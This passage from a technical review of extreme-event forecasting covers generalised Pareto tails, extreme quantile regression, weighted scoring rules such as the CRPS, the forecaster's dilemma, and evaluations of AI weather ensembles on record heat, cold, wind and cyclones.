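A threshold model at 6.0 m would not help, because it has the same shortage of data and cannot extrapolate. If the river has never passed 6.0 m, every label in the record is "no", and the best-fitting probability is zero. Distribution regression has the same problem above its highest cutoff.

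How much the tail model improves on the raw data depends on the quantile level. Suppose the tail is exactly exponential and the days are independent. With ten years of data and no predictors, the fourth-highest observation estimates the 99.9% quantile with a standard error of about 21 cm. A generalised Pareto tail fitted above the 95% quantile reduces this to 16 cm, or to 12 cm if the forecaster already knows that the shape is zero. This gain is useful but modest. The case for extrapolation is stronger at the 99.99% quantile, which ten years of daily data are too few to estimate directly.

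Padoan and Rizzelli argue that a forecast of future peaks should also include the uncertainty about the shape and scale. A Bayesian forecaster does this by averaging the tail over the plausible values of both. If shapes of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are equally plausible, the chance of passing 7.0 m averages 0.024%, compared with 0.019% for the middle shape, because the heaviest tail contributes most of the risk. They prove that intervals built from such predictions reach the stated coverage in very large samples, even though the generalised Pareto distribution is only an approximation. They apply the method to 30 years of summer temperatures in Milan and of daily Dow Jones losses. Their theory covers independent data and linear time series, but not the flexible models with many predictors that most forecasters now want to use.

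### Dutch rain

Water boards in the Netherlands pump out water ahead of heavy rain, so they need forecasts of amounts that few records contain. The European ensemble they rely on has 51 members, so it can't supply a quantile above level 51/52, or about 0.98, and its highest member tends to be too low. In *Improving precipitation forecasts using extreme quantile regression*, Velthoen, Cai and colleagues (2018) used that highest member as their predictor. They pooled data from eight stations for the summer half-years of 2011–2017, about 1,287 days per station. For wet days, they estimated the 95% quantile as a smooth curve, then extrapolated to higher quantiles with a single positive shape parameter for all days.

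They left out one year at a time and forecast it from the others. The extrapolated 99.5% quantile had a lower pinball loss than the climatological quantile up to 144 hours ahead. At level 51/52, which the ensemble can forecast directly, the new method was better than the ensemble, especially at short and very long lead times. A rival method that assumed linear quantiles did about equally well. Since the pooled data should contain around 50 cases above the 99.5% quantile, the experiment tested mild extrapolation, not forecasts of unprecedented events.

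Velthoen and colleagues also simulated data to compare their single-shape model with an estimator that lets the shape vary freely with the predictor. This more general estimator was the only method whose assumptions held in every simulation, but it clearly did worst in all of them because it had to estimate each local shape from very few observations. The single-shape model's accuracy depended on its assumption that the spread above the 95% quantile is the same every day. When this was true in simulations with 2,500 cases and a linear trend, its average squared error at level 0.995 was about a quarter of the linear method's. When the spread changed with the predictor, its error was slightly larger than the linear method's.

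*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2023) lets both scale and shape vary, but in small steps. Its method, gbex, starts with one scale and one shape for all days and adds hundreds of small decision trees that adjust them. It stops when more trees no longer improve the fit on held-out excesses. The fit is measured by the logarithmic score of the generalised Pareto tail, because the pinball loss is of little use with almost no data above the quantile.

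In one simulation, gbex was fitted to 2,000 cases with 40 predictors, only one of which mattered. The tail began at level 0.8, leaving 400 excesses. Over 1,000 repetitions, gbex's average errors at levels from 0.99 to 0.9995 were much smaller than those of two kinds of quantile forest and of a generalised Pareto tail that ignored the predictors. At level 0.9995, where one exceedance is expected in 2,000 cases, the forests sometimes had enormous errors. An additive model of the tail, which sums a separate curve for each predictor, was about as accurate with 4 predictors as gbex was with 40.

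They then fitted gbex to 3,256 days of rain at each of seven Dutch stations. The tail was heavier in summer and autumn than in winter and spring, which a single shape for the whole year would miss. The day of the year was the most important predictor of the shape at six stations. On the wettest day at each of three stations, when 50 to 67 mm fell, the forecast 99.95% quantile was comparable to the 75 mm threshold for a code orange warning.

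The three days are weak evidence that the method would work for the early warnings Velthoen and colleagues have in mind. They chose the days because it had rained hard, and the model's training data included those days. A warning based on the 99.95% quantile would also be issued at a 0.05% probability of the event, whereas the Dutch weather service requires 60% for code orange. The simulations are a better reason to trust the method.

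Other researchers start from the highest value in each block of time, such as a year, which has its own limiting distribution. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) fits that distribution using weights from a random forest and reports good results with many predictors, some of them irrelevant. The drawback of blocks is that if a year has three great floods, only the largest is used.

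### A flood in Bern

Pasche and Engelke replaced the trees with a neural network that processes the past ten days of data in order. They forecast the daily flow of the Aare at Bern from earlier flows there and at a station upstream, and from rain at six sites. They trained the network on 1930–1958 and tested it on the following 56 years without updating it. They treated flows above each day's 80% quantile as the tail.

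On 21 August 2005, the day before the largest flood on record at Bern, the network's forecast probability of passing the 100-year level the next day was 920 times its usual value. If the usual value is one day in 36,500, the forecast was about 2.5%. That is a strong signal from a model whose training data ended 47 years earlier, and it would justify action by anyone with a cost-loss ratio below that probability.

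Pasche and Engelke suggest, as an example of a warning system, an alarm that sounds whenever the chance reaches 100 times its usual value, or about 0.27%. The river passed the 100-year level in four episodes during the test period, and the alarm would have sounded before all of them. But it would have sounded 1.3 times a year on average, so there would have been around 70 false alarms. Four episodes are also a small sample, since a system that catches only half of all floods would catch four in a row one time in sixteen.

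The official forecasts in 2005 underestimated the flood, and the warnings came too late, partly because forecasters did not trust the extreme rain in their own predictions. Pasche and Engelke couldn't compare their network directly with the official forecasts, because the exact forecasts no longer exist. They compared it with other extreme quantile methods on 7,000 days of simulated data, where the true quantiles are known. The network had the smallest errors at high quantile levels, and its advantage grew with the level. The simulated outcomes depended on the previous five days, which suited a network that processes days in order.

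### Faults on a power network

Companies that repair storm-damaged power lines must decide days ahead how many crews to have ready. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, forecast the number of faults per day in districts run by Scottish Power Energy Networks in Scotland, England and Wales. They use quantile regression for each day's distribution up to a quantile level between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the district, and a version of the generalised Pareto distribution for whole numbers above that level. The scale of the Pareto distribution changes with the weather, but its shape is constant, because estimating a varying shape would need far more extreme days than each district has.

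In simulations based on real Scottish weather, Maia and colleagues compared this model with quantile regression alone. The table gives the typical error of each in the heavy-tailed case, with a shape of 0.3 and a constant scale.

| Level | Average true quantile (faults) | Error of quantile regression alone | Error with the Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 21.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
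| 0.999 | 38.8 | 12.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.9999 | 73.3 | 40.3 | 12.0 |

The two models have nearly equal errors at level 0.95, but at 0.999 the Pareto tail cuts the error by almost two-thirds. The test favours the Pareto tail because the simulated faults came from a distribution with a separate Pareto tail, and Maia and colleagues gave the model the point where that tail began. A third model, which fitted one parametric family to the whole distribution, was more accurate for ordinary days but much less accurate in the tail, with an error of 25.1 at level 0.999.

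The gains on real faults were smaller. Maia and colleagues tested the model on 14 years of data from ten districts, holding out one year at a time. The company sorts days into green, amber and red by the number of faults. Adding the Pareto tail improved the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve for most districts and colours. In Central & Fife, Mid Cheshire and Wirral, which have few red days, the tail made the model worse at ranking days by their chance of being red. Maia and colleagues used the held-out years to choose the predictors and the level where the tail begins, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

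The company's warning rule may be another reason. It shows red when the chance of a red day is above 20%, which is equivalent to the conditional 80% quantile being above the red threshold. Ordinary quantile regression can estimate that quantile well. The Pareto tail should be more useful to a planner who asks how many faults to prepare for in the worst storm in three years.

Engineers at the company began using the forecasts in October 2024. They reported that the forecasts were accurate enough to guide decisions and had helped shorten power cuts. These are the users' impressions, and there was no comparison group.

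### Where the tail should begin

The theory that excesses over a threshold u follow a generalised Pareto distribution holds in the limit, as u approaches the highest possible outcome, but a forecaster has to choose a threshold with enough data above it. If u is too low, the excesses do not yet follow this distribution, and if it is too high, there are too few of them to estimate the distribution well.

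The Gaussian forecast from earlier, with a mean of 3.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.7 m, shows the first problem. Its true 99.9% quantile is 5.66 m. A forecaster who knows that the limiting shape of a Gaussian tail is zero might extrapolate with an exponential tail that has the correct average excess.

| Tail begins at | Excesses in ten years | Extrapolated 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 80% quantile | 730 | 6.16 m |
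| 95% quantile | 182 | 5.80 m |
| 99% quantile | 36 | 5.67 m |

Starting at the 80% quantile makes the forecast 50 cm too high, no matter how many years of data there are. Estimating the shape instead of fixing it at zero would remove much of this error, because the fitted shape would be negative, but it would make the forecast noisier.

Forecasters can't choose the level just by comparing scores for the fitted tail, because each level leaves a different set of excesses to score. They usually try several levels and look for a range where the estimated shape is stable. Maia and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring probabilities for the three colours, which are the same events whatever the level. In Pasche and Engelke's simulations, the choice seemed to matter less than usual, apparently because the network was flexible enough to compensate for some of the error from a low starting level.

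### Changing tails and outcomes with a limit

The evidence on whether to hold the shape constant is mixed. The Dutch rain has a heavier tail in summer, yet the estimator with a freely varying shape did worst in simulation, and the best network in Pasche and Engelke's simulations used a constant shape. The length of the record explains much of this conflict. If a forecaster splits the 182 excesses from ten years evenly between four seasons, the standard error of each season's shape is about 0.16, so a difference of 0.1 between summer and winter would be too small to detect. Gbex had fewer than 700 excesses at each Dutch station, so its estimates of how the shape changes through the year are probably rough too.

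A changing climate or market is a more serious problem, because extrapolation assumes that the future tail resembles the past one. At Bern, the river should have exceeded the 100-year level estimated from 1930–1958 less than once in the next 56 years, but it did so in four separate episodes. Swiss authorities found an abrupt change in extreme flows in the 1990s but could not identify the cause. A conditional model works better if the change appears in its predictors, for example as more rain or higher flows upstream. Over the test period, outcomes exceeded the network's quantiles only slightly more often than they should have. If the same rain began to produce higher floods, the model would be slower to reflect it.

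Another difficulty in markets is that bad days cluster. Chernozhukov and colleagues assume that one extreme event rarely follows closely on another, and they leave it to the user to check whether this is plausible. If crashes cluster, 182 excesses may represent only a few dozen separate episodes, and the shape is much less certain than the formula implies.

New extremes often occur when the predictors are also outside the range of the data. A generalised Pareto tail extends the distribution of the river's level for given rain, but it does not determine how the scale of that tail changes when the rain itself breaks the record. A neural network can behave arbitrarily for such rain, and Engelke and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They cite several studies in which AI weather models handled record-breaking weather less well than physical models did.

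Some outcomes have an upper limit. An insurer cannot lose more on a policy than the sum insured, and a district cannot lose more lines than it has. A negative shape allows for this, but the estimated limit is no more certain than the estimated shape. With a threshold of 4.0 m and a scale of 0.4 m, a shape of −0.2 puts the limit at 6.0 m and a shape of −0.1 puts it at 8.0 m. Someone who accepts the first estimate will conclude that the telephone exchange can't flood. The method that Velthoen and colleagues used for summer rain cannot represent a limit, because it requires a positive shape. They note that it would need extending before it could forecast winter rain, temperature or wind.

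## Full predictive distributions and how they are scored

A generalised Pareto tail covers only the outcomes above some high level, so forecasters usually combine it with a model of the outcomes below that level to get a full predictive distribution. A user can calculate expected damage from this distribution, as well as probabilities and quantiles. Suppose the town loses €2 million as soon as the river tops the 5.0 m levee, and another €4 million for each metre of overflow. With the Gaussian forecast for tomorrow, the expected damage is about €48,000. For the more variable river described earlier, which is just as likely to flood but floods twice as deep on average, it is about €64,000.

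### How forecasters produce a distribution

One way is to choose a family of curves and train a model to predict its parameters, as Baggio and Muzy did for wind and rain. Many weather services apply this idea to the output of an ensemble. A common method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), turns the ensemble's mean m and variance s² into a Gaussian with

mean = a + b·m

variance = c + d·s²

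The forecaster estimates the four constants from past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the river simulations average 3.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the estimates are a = 0.2 m, b = 1, c = 0.33 m² and d = 1. The forecast is then a Gaussian with a mean of 3.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.7 m.

A forecaster can also take the share of the ensemble's simulations above a threshold as the probability. This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it is crude for rare events. On a day with a 1.6% chance of flooding, even a perfect ensemble of 50 simulations has a 45% chance of containing no floods and so giving a probability of zero. Otherwise, it gives a probability of at least 2%.

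Generative AI models learn from past weather to produce many plausible futures. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a weather map. WeatherNext 2, from the same company, instead adds random disturbances inside a neural network. Such models run in minutes on a single graphics processor, which makes very large ensembles practical. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) uses such an ensemble to explore the heat that could have occurred that summer, and argues that smaller ensembles and extreme value theory miss some of the possibilities.

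All of these methods can describe ordinary days well but get the tail wrong. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) applied EMOS to European forecasts of temperature over land worldwide. EMOS made the forecasts more accurate overall, but three days ahead they predicted record heat about 1.4 times as often as it occurred. The researchers suggest the Gaussian's tail was too heavy for such events.

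### One score, added up in two ways

The most common score for a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the river stays at or below height z and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} is the Brier score for the event "the river passes z", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

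Suppose four equally likely simulations give peaks of 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 5.0 m, and the river peaks at 4.5 m. The forecast correctly gives a 100% chance that the river exceeds any height below 3.0 m and a 0% chance that it exceeds any height above 5.0 m, so only the heights in between contribute to the score.

| Thresholds | Forecast chance of passing | Passed? | Brier score | Brier score × 50 cm |
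|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0–3.5 m | 75% | yes | 0.0625 | 3.125 cm |
| 3.5–4.0 m | 50% | yes | 0.25 | 12.5 cm |
| 4.0–4.5 m | 25% | yes | 0.5625 | 28.125 cm |
| 4.5–5.0 m | 25% | no | 0.0625 | 3.125 cm |

The total is 46.875 cm. The CRPS is also twice the integral of the pinball loss over all quantile levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ pinball loss of Q(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

In the example, the forecast quantile is 3.0 m for levels up to 0.25, 3.5 m for levels up to 0.5, and so on.

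| Quantile levels | Forecast quantile | Average pinball loss | 2 × loss × 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 3.0 m | 18.75 cm | 9.375 cm |
| 0.25–0.5 | 3.5 m | 37.5 cm | 18.75 cm |
| 0.5–0.75 | 4.0 m | 31.25 cm | 15.625 cm |
| 0.75–1 | 5.0 m | 6.25 cm | 3.125 cm |

The total is again 46.875 cm. The two sums agree because both add up losses from the same wrong decisions. The decisions are those of imagined users, one for every combination of hazard threshold and cost-loss ratio, who each use the forecast to decide whether to act. If τ is one minus a user's cost-loss ratio, a user who waits and is flooded loses τ, as a share of the avoidable damage, and one who acts unnecessarily loses 1 − τ. For a fixed τ, adding these losses over all thresholds gives the pinball loss, as Ehm and colleagues showed. For a fixed threshold z that the river passes, the users who wrongly waited are those with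 τ up to F(z), and their losses add up to F(z)²/2. If the river stays below z, the losses of those who wrongly acted add up to (1 − F(z))²/2. Either way, the sum is half the Brier score. An exceedance probability describes the distribution at one threshold and a quantile describes it at one level τ, and the CRPS can be calculated by adding up either the Brier scores over all thresholds or twice the pinball losses over all levels.

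Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, also write the CRPS as

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The four simulations miss the outcome by 87.5 cm on average, and two random draws from them differ by 81.25 cm on average, so the score is 87.5 − 40.625 cm, the same as before. If the forecast is a single number, the second term disappears and the CRPS is the absolute error.

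The ordinary formula penalizes small ensembles because X and X′ can be the same simulation. The "fair" CRPS averages only over pairs of different simulations, which lowers the score in the example to 33.3 cm. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to compare weather ensembles of 32 to 64 members.

### Putting the weight on extremes

Errors in the tail barely change the CRPS. If the true distribution is G and the forecast is F, the expected score exceeds the best possible value by ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz. Suppose the river has the exponential tail from earlier, with a mean excess of 0.5 m over the levee, but the forecaster uses the Gaussian one. The forecast then understates the chance of passing 6.0 m by a factor of 12, yet this adds only 0.01 mm to an expected CRPS of about 40 cm. A 1 cm error in the mean of the Gaussian adds four times as much, so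 a forecaster who tunes a model to the CRPS has more reason to correct that error than the one in the tail.

The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each height by a weight w(z) before adding up:

weighted CRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

With a weight of 1 above 5.0 m and 0 below, the best possible expected score for the river falls from 40 cm to 8 mm. The wrong tail still adds 0.01 mm, but that is now 0.13% of the score instead of 0.003%. This makes the error easier to see, though a forecaster would still need many floods to distinguish it from chance.

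The same weighted score can be calculated by raising every simulated value and outcome below the threshold to the threshold, then computing the ordinary CRPS. This treats all outcomes below the threshold as the same, but days with such outcomes still count in the average. The score therefore penalizes false alarms, because any probability the forecast places above the threshold on those days adds to the penalty.

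Forecasters can instead weight the pinball losses by quantile level, which emphasises different days. Most dry days add almost nothing to a score that weights only heights above 5.0 m, because neither the forecast nor the river comes near that height. Dry days do count when the weight is on quantile levels above 0.99, because it then applies to the upper end of every day's forecast.

Forecasters should report a weighted score alongside the ordinary CRPS, because the weighted score excludes errors where the weight is zero. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests of two-day-ahead wind forecasts, two AI ensembles had a CRPS about 19% worse than a physics-based ensemble, yet scored better on wind above the local record. Forecasters should choose the weight before seeing the results. Taillardat and colleagues found in simulations that the ranking of forecasts can change with the threshold, so a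 forecaster who chose it afterward could pick one that favored their own forecast.

If a forecast consists of a few quantiles, the weighted interval score can take the place of the CRPS. Epidemiologists use it for forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. It begins with a score for one interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the interval

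The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m:

[½|y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

For tomorrow's river level, the median is 3.50 m and the 90% interval runs from 2.35 to 4.65 m. If the river reaches 4.90 m, it is 25 cm above the interval, so the interval score is 2.30 + 20 × 0.25, or 7.30 m. The weighted interval score is (0.70 + 0.05 × 7.30)/1.5, or 0.71 m. This is exactly twice the average pinball loss at levels 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, and it approaches the CRPS as more evenly spaced levels are added. The score doesn't measure the tail beyond the highest level used. The river forecasts with Gaussian and exponential tails have the same quantiles up to level 0.984, so they would receive identical scores if the highest level were 0.95.

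### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why forecasters should not be judged only on the cases where an extreme event happened. Under that rule, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. People judge forecasters this way when they ask, after a disaster, who predicted it.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and the distribution of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and issues it every time. The "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5. The table gives their average scores, where lower is better.

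| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the highest 5%. The threshold-weighted CRPS weights the same region, above 1.64, but ranks the extremist last because it also counts the many cases where the predicted extreme did not happen.

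Selecting cases by how extreme their outcomes are makes even a perfect forecast look too moderate. In this simulation, when the outcome is 3, the centre of the perfect forecast averages only 1, because most outcomes that high are largely due to unpredictable noise. But among the cases where the forecast is centred on 1, the outcomes average 1, as they should. The dilemma is therefore worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

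Lerch and colleagues trace the problem to a general result. If each day's score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, a forecaster scores best by reporting the true density times that weight, rescaled to add up to one, instead of the true density. A river forecaster judged only on days when the river exceeds 5.0 m would score best by cutting off the part of the bell curve below that height and announcing a 100% chance of flooding every day. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because it weights the thresholds inside the score, and those weights are the same whatever the outcome.

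They found the same effect in forecasts of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the best of four models had coefficients and volatility that changed over time. For growth in the current quarter, its CRPS was 0.292, compared with 0.330 for a simpler model with constant volatility. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, at 0.654 compared with 0.659, and its lead was larger for forecasts four quarters ahead. For the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the flexible model was again the best in most comparisons, and the current-quarter forecasts scored better than the year-ahead ones.

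To check forecasts for bias without causing this problem, Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by their predicted values. In his supermarket example, even when the forecast is sound, every item that sold nothing on a given day was over-forecast, because expected sales are always above zero, and the best-selling items will mostly look under-forecast. But among all the items with predicted sales of five, actual sales should average five. For flood probabilities, this is the ordinary calibration check.

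### Scoring with hardly any extremes

Weighted scores remove the incentive to exaggerate, but data on extremes remain scarce. Lerch and colleagues tested whether the scores help to identify the better of two forecasts and found little benefit overall. In one experiment, they drew samples of 100 from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared a Gaussian forecast with a mixture that was half Gaussian and half the true distribution. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores favoured the mixture less often, and some increasingly favoured the Gaussian.

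This happens because, when no outcome in the sample exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on the probability each forecast places above it, and the forecast with the lower probability scores better. Quantile forecasts have the same problem. Gandy, Jana and Veraart point out in *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (2020) that if every candidate for an extreme quantile is above the highest outcome on record, the lowest candidate has the smallest pinball loss.

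Gandy and colleagues propose testing the methods on a less extreme quantile with a correspondingly shorter record. Ten years of daily data should contain, on average, 0.365 days above the 99.99% quantile. One year should contain the same number above the 99.9% quantile, so estimating that quantile from one year requires equally severe extrapolation. The other nine years should contain about three days above it, enough for at least a rough check. The forecaster repeats this with each year in turn. In simulations, this procedure chose between methods better than the usual score did when a generalised Pareto tail fitted the different parts of the data reasonably well.

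Another option is the logarithmic score, which for a full distribution is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. In the river example, using the Gaussian tail instead of the exponential one raises this score about 70 times as much as a 1 cm error in the mean does, but raises the CRPS only a quarter as much as that error does. Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on the unweighted logarithmic score were often as good as, or better than, those based on weighted scores. They link this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which comparing likelihoods is the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions when one of them is true. The drawback is that an ensemble has no density until someone smooths it, and the smoothing determines much of the tail.

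### A wrong tail with a nearly perfect score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that choosing a better score cannot fully solve the problem. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

Their proof mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of a distribution F that has a heavier tail:

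(1 − λ)G + λF

However small λ is, the component with the heavier tail accounts for almost all of the mixture's probability at sufficiently extreme values. But as λ approaches zero, the mixture's expected score approaches the best possible one. Under the CRPS, the gap between the two is λ² times the gap for forecasting F itself.

Suppose the river's height follows a Gaussian distribution, and the forecaster mixes into that distribution, with a weight of 0.001, a second one whose chance of exceeding height z is (3.5/z)² for z above 3.5 m. The forecast's tail shape parameter ξ rises from 0 to 0.5, and its chance of exceeding 7.0 m rises almost 900-fold, from 0.00003% to 0.025%, but the expected CRPS increases by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

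Taillardat and colleagues had already shown this for the weighted CRPS. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scoring rules together does not help either.

Proper scores are still useful despite the theorem, because the true distribution has the best expected score and many wrong tails are bad enough to noticeably worsen the average score. But forecasters can't treat a small difference in scores as evidence that two tails are alike, or use scores to determine the value of ξ. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users seldom need ξ itself. They need a high quantile, or the average loss beyond it. Proper scores exist for both, although scoring the average loss also requires a forecast of the quantile.

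Scoring these quantities still requires a long record. In the river example, the mixture implies almost three days above 7.0 m in 30 years, so a 30-year record with none would cast some doubt on it. Forecasters therefore need to check the tail directly as well as the average score.

### AI weather forecasts of extremes

Early AI weather models produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which led them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a heatwave has a 20% chance, the average is only a little warmer than usual. As Van Velthoven and colleagues recount, a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that three such models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, compared with a physics-based forecast. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models extrapolate poorly. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even an ideal forecast of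 the average would show this pattern when the test includes only cases where a record was broken, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates single forecasts from both kinds of model in the same way before comparing them. After recalibration, the AI models had more potential to predict record events than the physics-based models in most cases. The recalibration uses the same data as the test, so forecasts made in practice might not achieve all of that potential.

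With an ensemble, a forecaster can look beyond the average. Collard, Gentine and Zheng (2025), in *Power Ensemble Aggregation for Improved Extreme Event AI Prediction*, forecast whether temperatures would exceed a local climatological quantile. They built an AI ensemble with 50 members and converted each member's temperature into its level s in the local climate, between 0 and 1. They then combined the levels with a power mean,

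(average of sᵖ)^(1/p),

which is the ordinary average when p is 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. Suppose that on one day all ten members of a small ensemble are at level 0.60, while on another nine are at 0.50 and one is at 0.99. The ordinary average is higher on the first day, at 0.60 to 0.55. With p = 10, the second day comes out higher, at 0.79 to 0.60, which is the right order for someone worried about extreme heat.

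Collard and colleagues found that the best exponent p for the power mean rose almost exponentially with the quantile level that defined the event. In tests of seven-day-ahead forecasts for 2015–2018, the power mean had a higher AUC than the ensemble mean at every quantile level, and the gain was larger for rarer heat. They did not compare it with a physics-based ensemble, and the ensemble mean is a weak baseline because it discards the spread. The power mean also only ranks days, so a user would have to convert a value such as 0.79 into a probability before comparing it with a cost-loss ratio.

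Newer studies evaluate the AI ensembles' probabilities directly. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The results are for forecasts three days ahead, except in the last row, which covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

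| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Physics with EMOS | Physics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS improvement over physics alone | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
| Brier score improvement, records | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records observed ÷ records forecast | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Share of records above every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The AI ensembles kept their advantage on records, and they predicted about as many records as occurred. The last row counts only records that occurred, so it favours forecasts that predict too many. EMOS does as well as the AI models in that row but worse on the Brier score, which also counts false alarms.

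The ranking also depends on which data are used as the true temperature. Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so researchers use reconstructions that combine observations with a weather model. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European Centre's high-resolution forecasts, which are also part of the AI models' training data. This dataset contained 795,818 record cases in 2022, while ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When the forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models did better again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 improving the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. The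 station results make the AI advantage on heat fairly convincing, although the study covers only one year.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested more extreme events, using ERA5, a coarser grid and four AI ensembles. They raised the threshold in steps above the local record for the month. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's when the threshold was set at the record. It was 55–62% better at the highest threshold, which was two standard deviations of the monthly maximum above the record.

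That larger figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 28 cases passed the highest threshold, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat above that threshold 8.3 times as often as it occurred, so another ensemble could score better just by predicting it less often. Three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one on the 28 cases and made up for it on the rest. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but a town that wants warning of unprecedented heat also needs good forecasts when it occurs. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that part of the growing advantage may come from a mismatch between ERA5's climate, which defines the records, and the physics-based model's climate.

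The results for cold are more reassuring. At the equivalent threshold, with 203 cases, all four AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on the events that occurred. For wind, three of them beat it at the record threshold, but two of those three no longer did so at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for forecasts made two days ahead.

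AI forecasts of tropical cyclones are also weakest on strong wind. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so in 78%. Both AI ensembles tended to underestimate the peak winds more than the physics-based ensemble did, and their spread was also miscalibrated. A port could therefore rely on the AI forecasts more for judging whether a cyclone will hit than for judging whether its cranes will withstand the wind.

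## Calibration in the tail

Because average scores can miss a wrong tail, forecasters also check directly whether extreme outcomes are as frequent and as large as predicted.

### What calibration means for each format

If exceedance probabilities are calibrated, the river tops the levee on 2% of the days with a 2% forecast. A conditional quantile at level 0.99 is calibrated if the river rises above it on 1% of days. This should hold over the whole record and within any group of days the forecaster could have picked out in advance, such as spring days or days after heavy rain.

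For a full predictive distribution, forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT). This is F(Y), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. If the river peaks at 4.2 m tomorrow, the PIT is 0.84. When the forecasts are right,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ Q(u)) = u,

so over many days the PIT values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean that the forecasts are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide. An even spread implies that the river passes the forecast quantile at every level as often as it should, so this one check covers all the quantiles.

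Evenly spread probability integral transform (PIT) values show only that forecasts are calibrated on average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Allen and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster who predicts Gaussian outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Half of each forecast's probability follows the correct curve, and the other half follows a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Every forecast is biased, but the PIT values are spread evenly.

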